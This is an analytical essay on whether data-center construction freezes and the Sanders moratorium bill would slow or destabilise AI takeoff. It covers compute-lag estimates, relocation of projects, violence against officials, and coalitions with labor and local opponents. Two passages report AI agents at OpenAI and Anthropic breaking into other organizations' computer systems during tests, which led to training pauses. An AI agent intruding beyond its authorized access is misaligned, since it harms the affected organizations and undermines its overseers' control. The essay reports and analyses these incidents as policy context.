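The lag from a temporary delay is at most *s* × *d*, or 5.4 months here, whatever the growth rate. If companies abandon projects for good, the lag lasts until growth elsewhere makes up the loss, which takes much longer when growth is slow.

Growth in compute may well slow. Epoch AI's essay predicted that each tenfold increase in a company's compute would add about a year to its lead times, so a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of around 2030, as the trend at the time suggested. AI chip sales had shown no such slowdown by October 2026. If growth does slow, permanently refused sites will delay compute for longer than they would have in 2026.

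### Before takeoff and during it

Before takeoff, a shortage of compute delays the point when AI becomes good enough to speed up its own development, but by less than the lag in compute, because software keeps improving too. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better software halves the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. In the main example, compute doubles every 10 months, so a 4.2-month lag is a shortfall of 0.42 of a doubling. Hardware and software together provide 1/10 + 1/8 = 0.225 doublings a month, so they make up the shortfall in about 1.9 months.

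The true figure is probably between 1.9 and 4.2 months. Researchers need compute to test new ideas, so a shortage would also slow software progress. But a laboratory could protect its most important work by moving compute from customers to training. Epoch AI thought laboratories might keep increasing the size of their training runs fivefold each year for another year or two by devoting a larger share of their compute to training, even if their total compute grew more slowly. The delay would then mainly affect people who use AI, and takeoff might begin on schedule.

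Once takeoff begins, AI can improve its own software on chips that companies already have, which a moratorium on new data centers does not affect. If this sped up software progress to one doubling a month, the same shortage of compute would delay progress by about 12 days. The monthly doubling is hypothetical, and the delay would be longer if progress depended on experiments that needed many more chips.

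Construction times also delay the effect of new resistance. Goldman puts the typical construction time after permits at 18 to 24 months, so refusing a permit on the day takeoff begins would not reduce the supply of compute for about that long. In *AI 2027*, takeoff is over by then. If takeoff lasts three years, Davidson's median estimate, the refusal would affect roughly the second half. Opponents who want to slow takeoff by blocking construction would need to do much of the blocking before takeoff begins.

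Political delay would do more to slow the parts of takeoff that need new hardware. Companies would still need more data centers to train much larger models and to run enough copies of an AI to replace millions of workers. The robot factories that Davidson and Hadshar describe would also need land, power and materials, in places where people could object. A country could therefore have extremely capable AI software for some time before the software changed most physical work.

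AI might shorten construction as well. Goldman thinks heavy spending alone could cut the time to build a data center to as little as a year, and Epoch AI suggests that robots and automated design could shorten lead times further. Public hearings and lawsuits would not necessarily get faster. If construction took six months and approval took twelve, permitting would go from a minor part of the schedule to most of it, and governments would face more pressure to skip it.

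## Whether such a brake makes takeoff safer or more chaotic

A delay of a few months could make takeoff safer if people use the time to prepare. It could also make takeoff more dangerous by changing where companies build, which of them lead and how openly they work.

### What a delay could buy

A delay would give alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, more time to succeed before takeoff. But researchers often need to study the newest models, so a delay in new models also delays some of the research. Legislators don't depend on new models in this way, and a few more months could matter to the FRONTIER Act, which still had no agreed text at the end of November 2026.

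Scarcer chips would also limit a sudden jump. If a laboratory got AI to do a researcher's job, it could run only as many copies as it had chips for. If compute doubles every ten months, a 4.2-month lag would leave the laboratory with about 750,000 copies instead of a million. That would slow the jump a little but hardly prevent it.

Officials who refuse data centers may become more willing to refuse other things. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to voluntarily halt the riskier kinds of genetic engineering research, because scientists disagreed about whether it was safe. A board of residents questioned both sides for months, then recommended allowing the work with more precautions than federal rules required. The council made the precautions legally binding in February 1977, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centers of biotechnology.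 But the council had power over the research itself, while a county that refuses a data center decides only whether it gets built there.

The public is also better organized than it was. Data Center Watch counted 843 opposition groups by June 2026, and they already know how to fill a hearing or force a referendum. If an AI system did something alarming, these groups could press for stricter rules much sooner than a new movement could.

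Andy Masley, a writer who worries about advanced AI but disputes many popular claims about data centers, doubts that these groups would ask for such rules. He points to a Heatmap poll in which people explained in their own words why they opposed data centers, and very few gave a reason related to AI safety. He suspects that the backlash is neutral or somewhat bad for safety, though he is not very confident. One of his fears is that voters will credit a politician who backs a moratorium with doing something about AI, and then see less need for a law on the models themselves.

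New York now has both a law on advanced AI models and a pause on large data centers, so the two can coexist. But the law came first, so New York doesn't show whether a pause makes a later safety law harder to pass.

### Construction that moves

Masley expects that state restrictions will mostly move data centers elsewhere. He cites an estimate by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI by about 5 to 10 hours, even if none of the blocked projects relocated. Several large states acting together would cause a longer delay, but they would also give developers more reason to leave the country.

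Developers who leave the United States would most likely go to the Persian Gulf. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data center takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates and 24 months in the United States. If political resistance delayed American projects by a year, a developer could save 14 months by building in the Emirates. American officials would have less power to inspect the site or shut it down, and local residents could not vote out the government that approved it.

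But the Gulf has its own risks. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that if war in the Middle East delayed Emirati projects by a year and a half, the UAE would fall to fourth in their ranking. Washington has also required export licenses for advanced chips going to the Gulf and can attach security conditions to them, which may give it more leverage over an American company's data center in Abu Dhabi than over one in Ohio.

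Other developers will stay in the country but generate their own power off the grid. *Anti-Data-Center Revolt Gains Traction* notes that a growing number of data centers have private power plants. These let developers avoid some officials who might refuse them, and can expose neighbors to more pollution. In Memphis, xAI ran gas turbines at its Colossus data center for about a year before the county health department issued a permit for 15 of them in July 2025. Gas plants still need air permits, but the requirement constrains developers only if officials are willing to enforce it.

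Data centers in orbit would not be subject to zoning. Google announced plans in November 2025 to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027, and SpaceX asked federal regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. But Google's researchers estimated that computing in orbit could not compete on cost until launch costs fell to about $200 per kilogram, which might happen by the mid-2030s. Orbit is therefore not yet an alternative for a project that a county refuses in 2026. Launches also need federal licenses and are hard to hide.

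### Companies with finished sites

Most freezes spare data centers that are already running or under construction, so they favor companies that built early. A new 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. An AI developer can also use the site to train better models, which attract more customers and help develop the next models.

A company that fell behind might skip safety tests to catch up. OpenAI would have reason to worry about falling behind, because all of its planned construction is in states whose new governors had backed a pause. But a company with a secure lead could slow down with less risk of being overtaken, and a few leading companies might reach an agreement more easily than many. Events in 2026 don't show which effect is stronger, because the statewide freezes were too recent to have changed the companies' ranking.

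Masley thinks perhaps a dozen large campuses do most of the training that produces dangerous abilities, and he knows of none that opponents have blocked. Restrictions on other sites would mainly make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users. The models would keep improving while the public had less experience of what they could do.

### Chips and software that pile up

A halt might also lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. If chips and better software accumulate in the meantime, a laboratory could put them all to use at once. AI researchers call an unused reserve of chips a compute overhang. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Sam Altman argued that developing AI sooner could make takeoff slower, because the overhang would be smaller. A year later, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip production, which would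 have made any overhang larger.

The risk from a brake depends on which activities it stops. Suppose companies halted all large training runs for a year but kept buying chips and improving software at recent rates. Their computing power would grow about 2.5 times, and software efficiency, which doubles every eight months, would make each chip about 2.8 times as effective. The first training run after the halt could then use about seven times as much effective compute as the last one before it. Researchers would have missed the intermediate models, which might have revealed problems while those problems were still small. At the same rates, a two-week pause would allow an increase of only about 8%.

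A freeze on construction would cause a much smaller jump. Suppose total computing power was due to grow from 1 to 2.5 over a year, but 45% of the new chips had to wait for buildings. Companies would have 1.825 in use at the end of the year instead of 2.5. If every waiting chip started running on the day the freeze ended, the total would jump by 37%. In practice the total would rise more gradually, because data centers take many months to build.

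The estimate also assumes that manufacturers would keep making chips that buyers couldn't install. Manufacturers might instead make fewer chips or sell them elsewhere. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that companies may increasingly commit to delivery dates, in which case chips could sit in warehouses until power is available.

The halt in nuclear testing is a precedent for the more worrying case. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without signing a treaty. The Soviet Union kept developing weapons during the halt, and when it resumed testing in September 1961, it exploded dozens of bombs in about two months, including the largest ever. The halt was more like a pause in AI training while companies keep buying chips than a pause in construction.

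### Secret and military projects

Companies currently train the most advanced models at a few enormous sites that give off a lot of heat. Masley considers this lucky because it helps outsiders know where the training happens. If opponents make large sites too difficult to build, companies may divide the work among smaller ones. They may also seek government protection. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the Justice Department has already argued that xAI is "vital" to national security.

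None of this shows that opposition has pushed a project into secrecy. The Energy Department announced which of its sites it was offering for data centers, and satellites can photograph large buildings on military land too. A secret project could hide what happened inside a building more easily than the building itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed break-ins by their AI agents in 2026, but a classified laboratory might not be allowed to disclose such incidents.

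### Violence and threats in 2026

The most serious violence linked to the backlash so far occurred on April 6, 2026, when someone fired 13 shots at the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a city councilor who had supported a $500 million data center, and left a note opposing data centers. Gibson and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside, and neither was hurt. City officials had approved rezoning for the project five days earlier. Police called the shooting isolated, according to Semafor's *Data-center proponents targeted by shooter* (2026), and had not announced an arrest by late October.

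On April 10 a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. He has pleaded not guilty to federal and state charges, including two of attempted murder. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026) reports that in July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing. A federal affidavit says he had written about the danger AI poses to humanity. If so, his motive was different from that of people who are angry about a data center near their homes.

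*Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026) classified both attacks as terrorism but found no link between them and no coordinated campaign, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026). Nobody died in either attack.

Some accounts also include a plot against a June event at the White House. The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) lists data centers' water use among the plotters' motives. Abrams describes a weaker connection, citing an affidavit that alleges one suspect had been in contact with a group whose complaints included data centers.

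Threats are much more common than attacks. ynet's *האמריקאים יוצאים נגד ה-AI* cites CNN's finding that police in dozens of communities had received more than 100 calls in a year about threats connected with data centers, and that very few led to violence. The Soufan Center found hundreds of threatening posts on X and Reddit between July 2025 and July 2026, a small fraction of the opposition it monitored. The direct threats were mostly against buildings and equipment. Overall discussion of data centers had also risen since April, so an increase in threats doesn't necessarily mean that a larger share of opponents are making them.

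Officials may receive threats even if they oppose construction. In August the council in Marshall, Michigan, passed a one-year moratorium, and the following week police warned its members of a credible death threat, according to Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects*. Nobody had established whether the sender supported or opposed data centers. Leaders of Tyrone Township, also in Michigan, received violent messages from around the country even though the township had a moratorium and no data center planned. The messages followed a video of officials declining to say whether they had signed nondisclosure agreements, according to Scripps News' *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*.

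These threats can damage local politics even when no one is hurt. The treasurer of Saline Township resigned in May, citing threats. Emporia, Kansas, moved two commission meetings online and dropped public comment. Such measures protect officials but deprive peaceful residents of a way to be heard. McCabe warns that people are more likely to turn to violence when they conclude that peaceful methods cannot work.

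If McCabe is right, letting towns refuse data centers might reduce the risk of violence, and overriding their votes might increase it. The known cases are too few to test this. The shooting at Gibson's home came after opponents lost a zoning decision, but the threat in Marshall came after opponents won. Abrams recommends that governments answer public concerns and have police watch for signs of violent intent instead of treating opposition in general as a security threat.

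Leicht points out that even a fast takeoff would not protect a country from terrorism or attacks on supply chains. A serious attack could also lead a government to put AI development under military protection, with less public oversight.

### Brakes aimed at dangerous training

A data center freeze is untargeted because it stops a building that would store hospital records as well as one that would train a dangerous model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic adopted more targeted brakes after their AI agents broke into other organizations' computer systems during tests.

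OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported.

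These pauses slow the work that the companies consider dangerous but leave construction alone. Each company lifts its pause when it judges its own models safe enough, and it loses ground to competitors while it waits. A state freeze is binding on developers, and a governor or legislature can lift it, but the conditions for lifting it are unrelated to whether AI is safe. New York's pause ends within a year, and the main bills in Texas concern water, noise, taxes and the grid. Cambridge's 1977 rules were binding on researchers and tied to the danger of their work, though the halt that preceded them was voluntary.

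Employees of AI companies also supported slower development in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter imposes no pause that could later be lifted, and it will slow development only if employers or governments act on it. The signers have some leverage because their employers need their skills. Objections from OpenAI's staff had already helped persuade its president not to give another $25 million to a super PAC.

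There is little evidence that public anger made these targeted brakes easier to adopt. Seven in ten Americans opposed a nearby data center by June 2026, yet the companies paused training only after the break-ins, which suggests the break-ins were the main cause. Public hostility may have made it riskier to continue as if nothing had happened, but only testimony or internal records from the companies could show that it affected their decisions.

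### When each side would be right

A construction freeze is most likely to make takeoff safer if many states adopt it together, so that developers can't just move, and Congress uses the time to pass rules for AI models. It would help even more if officials tied the end of the freeze to those rules. Masley says he could be wrong about the backlash if it led to a national moratorium, with export controls strict enough to keep China from catching up. That combination would remove the easiest destinations for displaced projects, though companies could still improve their software on existing chips.

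A brake is more likely to make takeoff chaotic if states act separately and reverse themselves after each election. Leicht thinks such volatile politics would make any sound AI policy less likely. Companies might then rush to build before the next freeze, while researchers and legislators could not count on extra time. The danger would be greatest if a government ended a long halt during a military crisis, when it would have strong reasons to use every available chip and keep the results secret.

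## The Sanders moratorium bill, and whether AI safety advocates should join local and labor opposition

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would freeze data center construction nationwide and tie the end of the freeze to rules for AI models. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the bill on March 25, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced a House version in June. AI safety advocates, who want to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, disagree about whether to support the bill and whether to join the residents and unions who oppose the buildout for other reasons.

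### What the bill would stop

The bill covers any data center used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers, both typical of AI computing. A company could still build a data center that stored hospital records in ordinary racks.

The Sanders bill would ban starting or continuing construction of AI data centers from the day it became law. State freezes have mostly spared projects already under construction, but the Sanders bill would stop those too. It would also ban "upgrading" existing AI data centers. Because the bill's definition of a data center includes server racks, replacing old racks with new ones might be illegal even in a finished building.

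Companies could not easily avoid the moratorium by building abroad, because the bill would ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. No country has such laws now, so the ban would at first apply everywhere. But Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so the ban's effect would depend heavily on how far American export rules reach products made overseas.

A national freeze would delay compute far more than state freezes would. Suppose the United States builds three-quarters of the world's new AI capacity, additions double every ten months, and every American addition arrives a year late. World additions would fall to about 58% of the planned amount (0.25 + 0.75 × 2^(−1.2) ≈ 0.58), which puts them about 8 months behind schedule. The same calculation gave about 3 months for a one-year delay in the states likely to restrict data centers.

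### What would end the freeze

The freeze has no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws that together met a list of conditions and explicitly lifted the moratorium. The laws would have to require the federal government to review and approve AI products before release, partly to ensure that they did not threaten "the future of humanity". They would also have to give workers a share of the gains from AI and prevent it from displacing them. New data centers could not raise anyone's utility bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and affected communities could reject them.

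Some of these conditions would be very hard to meet. In PJM's territory, for example, a data center can raise other people's bills even if it pays for its own power lines.

A later Congress could also lift the moratorium with an ordinary law, even if none of the bill's conditions had been met. Safety advocates who supported the bill for its review of AI products would therefore have no guarantee that the review would happen.

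### How much of the bill concerns catastrophe

The bill opens with 16 findings, most of which quote technology executives and AI researchers. One cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out". Six describe calls to regulate, slow or stop AI development, including a 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause and a later statement against building superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people). Several others contain predictions of enormous job losses. Only one concerns the size and electricity use of a data center, and none mentions water.

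Supporters have often emphasized reasons other than the safety of humanity, although *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, called the bill a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity". The Senate bill refers to the future of humanity, while *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, refers to "long-term economic and social stability", although she also spoke of "existential harm". *Congress*, an appeal by the environmental group Food & Water Watch for letters supporting the bill, argues only from water, energy, climate and harm to communities.

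Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, a critique of the bill, treats Sanders's concern about AI safety as sincere. But when a reader objected that the critique ignored the bill's findings, the critique's author replied on Asterisk that Sanders's public statement had led with electricity costs, the environment and jobs. Voters and legislators will hear far more about those public arguments than about the findings.

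### After the midterms

When Sanders introduced the bill, the Associated Press thought it unlikely to advance in either chamber (PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). It still had few supporters in Congress at the start of July (Siegel and Portuondo, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Later that month, Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, threatened a national moratorium if AI did not get guardrails (Siegel, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*, 2026).

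The elections made that threat more credible. Pallone is in line to chair the committee in January 2027 (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). On November 17, House Democrats and two members-elect held a press conference urging Congress to pass the bill (Times Republican, 2026, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*). Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the committee until January, remained firmly opposed, *Daily on Energy* reported the next day (Patteson and Merino, 2026).

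A national freeze before 2029 is unlikely. The Sanders bill will expire with the current Congress on January 3, so its sponsors must reintroduce it. The House version began with ten supporters, including Ocasio-Cortez. The new Senate, with 56 Democrats, could not pass the bill without Republican votes. If President Trump vetoed it, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, or 290 representatives and 67 senators. Even if every Democrat voted to override, at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives would have to join them.

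### The case for joining

Opponents of data centers have three things the AI safety movement lacks: hundreds of local groups, victories in almost every referendum in November, and knowledge of how to use veto points. In an ABC News poll, 66% of Americans opposed building more data centers anywhere in the country (American Journal News, *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion*, 2026). By contrast, safety advocates worked hard to elect Alex Bores to Congress, but he lost his primary by about four points.

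Safety advocates and local opponents can work together without sharing motives, since a vote against rezoning counts the same whether the voter fears noise or human extinction. Many local opponents also dislike AI for reasons beyond the neighborhood, such as lost jobs and the power of technology companies, so their concerns may be closer to those of safety advocates than they first appear.

The threat of a moratorium could also help advocates win milder rules. Public First's Brad Carson argued in March that the White House was taking a risk by relying on limited regulation. If that approach failed, he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), "plan B is Bernie at the moment." A company that finds safety reviews burdensome may accept them if the likely alternative is a ban on construction.

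Safety advocates could partner with the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. Its *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* calls for a temporary national freeze and cites the Sanders bill as a strong example. But the institute wants the freeze to give states, towns and utility regulators time to protect residents, which they could do without any rules for AI models. It also wants the freeze to be "time-bound", while the Sanders bill has no deadline.

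Some safety advocates suggest adding a clause on untested AI models to local data center bans. A county probably could not enforce such a clause, but voters would have to think about what an untested model is. The clause could also endanger the ban. Federal law reserved reactor safety to the federal government, and California's nuclear moratorium survived in 1983 because the state gave economic reasons for it. Congress has not reserved AI safety to the federal government, but if it did, developers could use a town's stated fears about AI models to argue for overturning its zoning.

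### What safety advocates could lose

Many safety advocates think the freeze is aimed at the wrong thing, because companies could keep training more dangerous models with the chips they already have.

Sanders has a second bill that addresses part of this objection. In September he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had safety rules in place (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). According to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and both chambers' versions are in committee. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice that many operations, so the pause would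 cover every leading model.

The permanent ban is harder to interpret. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would cover systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", a definition that some models already on sale might meet. Still, a safety advocate can support this bill without taking a position on data centers, and it would restrict existing compute as well as new sites.

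Joining could also tie AI safety to one party. All ten of the House bill's original supporters were Democrats, and its best-known sponsors are on the party's left. Opponents could dismiss later rules for AI models as more of the same environmental populism. But some Republicans also oppose data centers. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, called for a moratorium the week after the midterms, and Roger Marshall of Kansas said in July that he would "certainly support" local ones, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Two senators are too few to make the issue bipartisan in Congress, but they give safety advocates someone to approach besides Sanders.

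A more serious danger is that the other partners will settle for lower electricity bills. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act. The act would direct state regulators to consider charging data centers of 100 megawatts or more the full cost of grid upgrades, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality* (2026). Regulators would not have to adopt the charge, and Senate Democrats blocked the bill.

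Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, plans a "mega data center bill" for the new Congress. The bill would address electricity costs, water, farmland and secrecy agreements, according to *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* (Saxena, 2026). It would do little about the AI models that run in the data centers.

The permitting bill that came before the Senate in November would be even worse for someone who wants to slow AI. It would charge large data centers for grid upgrades, but it would also speed up approval of the power plants and lines they need. Household bills could fall while AI companies get compute sooner. "We'd be silly not to take this win," said Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat who helped write the bill (The Standard's *US Congress gets first post-'Blue Wave' crack at data centers*). The Senate passed it, but seven House Democrats urged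 colleagues to reject it, partly because they thought it would speed up data centers on federal land (Common Dreams' *Key House Committee Democrats Urge No Vote*).

Supporters of an alliance can reply that safety advocates will have no say in the settlement if they stay out of the negotiations. That is true, but they could take part and still get little. In December 2022, some people worried about AI were considering an alliance with artists who opposed image generators. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued then that people with other motives would produce good safety rules only by coincidence, and that bad rules could be hard to replace. He was mainly worried about limits on training data, which might also deprive safety researchers of data they needed. A construction freeze would be easier to undo because Congress can lift it, but a permanent deal on utility bills and land use could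 leave legislators reluctant to pass another AI law.

### Claims about water and power

Some safety advocates also hesitate to join because popular arguments against data centers contain errors. In 2025 Andy Masley found that *Empire of AI*, a bestseller by the journalist Karen Hao, had overstated a planned data center's water use relative to a Chilean city's about a thousandfold. The error came from official figures in the wrong unit, and Hao corrected the passage.

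The error is less clear in the Food & Water Watch letter's warning that AI in the United States could consume more water than 18.5 million households. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons directly in 2023, plus 211 billion through the power plants that supplied them. In the laboratory's highest forecast, their electricity use reaches about 3.3 times its 2023 level by 2028. If both kinds of water use grew as fast, the total would be about 750 billion gallons a year, or 111 gallons a day for each of the 18.5 million households. An average American family uses about 300 gallons a day, so the claim is too high by nearly a factor of three, even counting data centers that don't run AI.

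The same letter says AI will use more electricity than 28 million households. At about 10,500 kilowatt-hours each, those households would use 294 terawatt-hours a year, which is below the laboratory's range of 325–580 terawatt-hours for all data centers in 2028, so the claim is plausible. Safety advocates could use the electricity figure and leave out the one about water, but reporters and legislators may still associate them with everything their allies say. An expert caught exaggerating about water would find it harder to persuade a skeptical senator about something as difficult to verify as an AI's hidden goals.

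### Unions on both sides

Labor would be a powerful ally, but unions disagree about the buildout. North America's Building Trades Unions, a federation of 14 unions with more than three million members, supports data centers because they create construction work. Electricians have especially good reason to support them because data centers need so much wiring. When Michigan's governor announced the Saline Township data center, she said it would create more than 2,500 union construction jobs but only about 450 permanent on-site jobs. Construction workers therefore benefit most if companies keep starting new projects.

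Other unions are more worried about what AI will do once the data centers open. The Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, backed California bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person aboard heavy self-driving trucks. The governor vetoed both. Screen actors struck for 118 days in 2023 and won rules on consent and pay when studios make digital copies of them. These unions wanted limits on how employers use AI, which a zoning board cannot impose.

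The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, represents both electricians and actors. In October 2025 it published AI principles that call for stronger bargaining rights, worker training, transparency and limits on harmful uses of AI at work. A halt to data center construction would divide its members, and the principles do not call for one.

Sanders's bill tries to satisfy both groups by requiring union jobs at data centers built after the freeze. But construction workers would lose work as soon as the freeze began, without knowing when it would end. A developer could make them a better offer by agreeing to use union labor right away, and the building trades might then lobby for the project. Gina Hinojosa's conditions for lifting her promised moratorium in Texas also include union labor, so construction unions could help end a freeze without any new rules for AI models.

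### What safety organizations have asked for

The best-known safety organizations have mostly asked for limits on AI training rather than data center construction. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organized both the 2023 letter and the statement against superintelligence that the Sanders bill quotes, and did not ask for a halt to data centers in either. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that protests outside AI companies' offices, wants an international treaty to pause training of the most powerful systems.

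The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that building superintelligence with current methods would probably kill everyone, published a draft treaty in November 2025. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Sanders and Casar's bill, and require countries to put large clusters of chips under monitoring. A freeze on new data centers could make monitoring easier by limiting the number of clusters, but inspectors would still have to find out what the existing chips were doing.

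Public First also campaigns for rules on AI models. Carson's remark about plan B was a warning to the White House, not an endorsement of Sanders's bill. Supporting a construction ban would put the group at odds with Anthropic, a major donor that needs new data centers.

### The coalition against the Clinch River reactor

In the 1970s and early 1980s, arms control advocates joined environmentalists and free-market conservatives to fight a nuclear reactor that the federal government wanted to build on the Clinch River in Tennessee. The reactor would make more plutonium than it consumed, and arms control advocates feared that trade in plutonium would help more countries build nuclear weapons. President Jimmy Carter tried to cancel the project in 1977 for that reason. Environmental groups worried about accidents and waste. Conservatives objected to the subsidy as the estimated cost rose from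 about $400 million to more than $3 billion.

Congress kept funding the project through Carter's presidency, and Ronald Reagan supported it. But in October 1983 the Senate voted 56 to 40 against further funding, although its majority leader, Howard Baker, came from Tennessee. Some senators who had little sympathy for the project's other opponents voted against it because of its cost.

The conservatives got everything they wanted, because the spending stopped. The arms control advocates got less, because although the United States never built a commercial reactor of this kind, France started up a large one in 1985 and the Soviet Union kept running its own. Environmentalists stopped one reactor, but utilities went on opening ordinary reactors they had already started building.

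These partners had to agree only on the vote to cancel. Opponents of a single data center are in a similar position, so a safety advocate can join them without negotiating over AI policy. A national moratorium would require its supporters to agree on when construction could resume. Residents might then accept lower bills and a say over sites, and construction unions might accept guaranteed work, before Congress had passed any of the safety rules advocates had joined to get.
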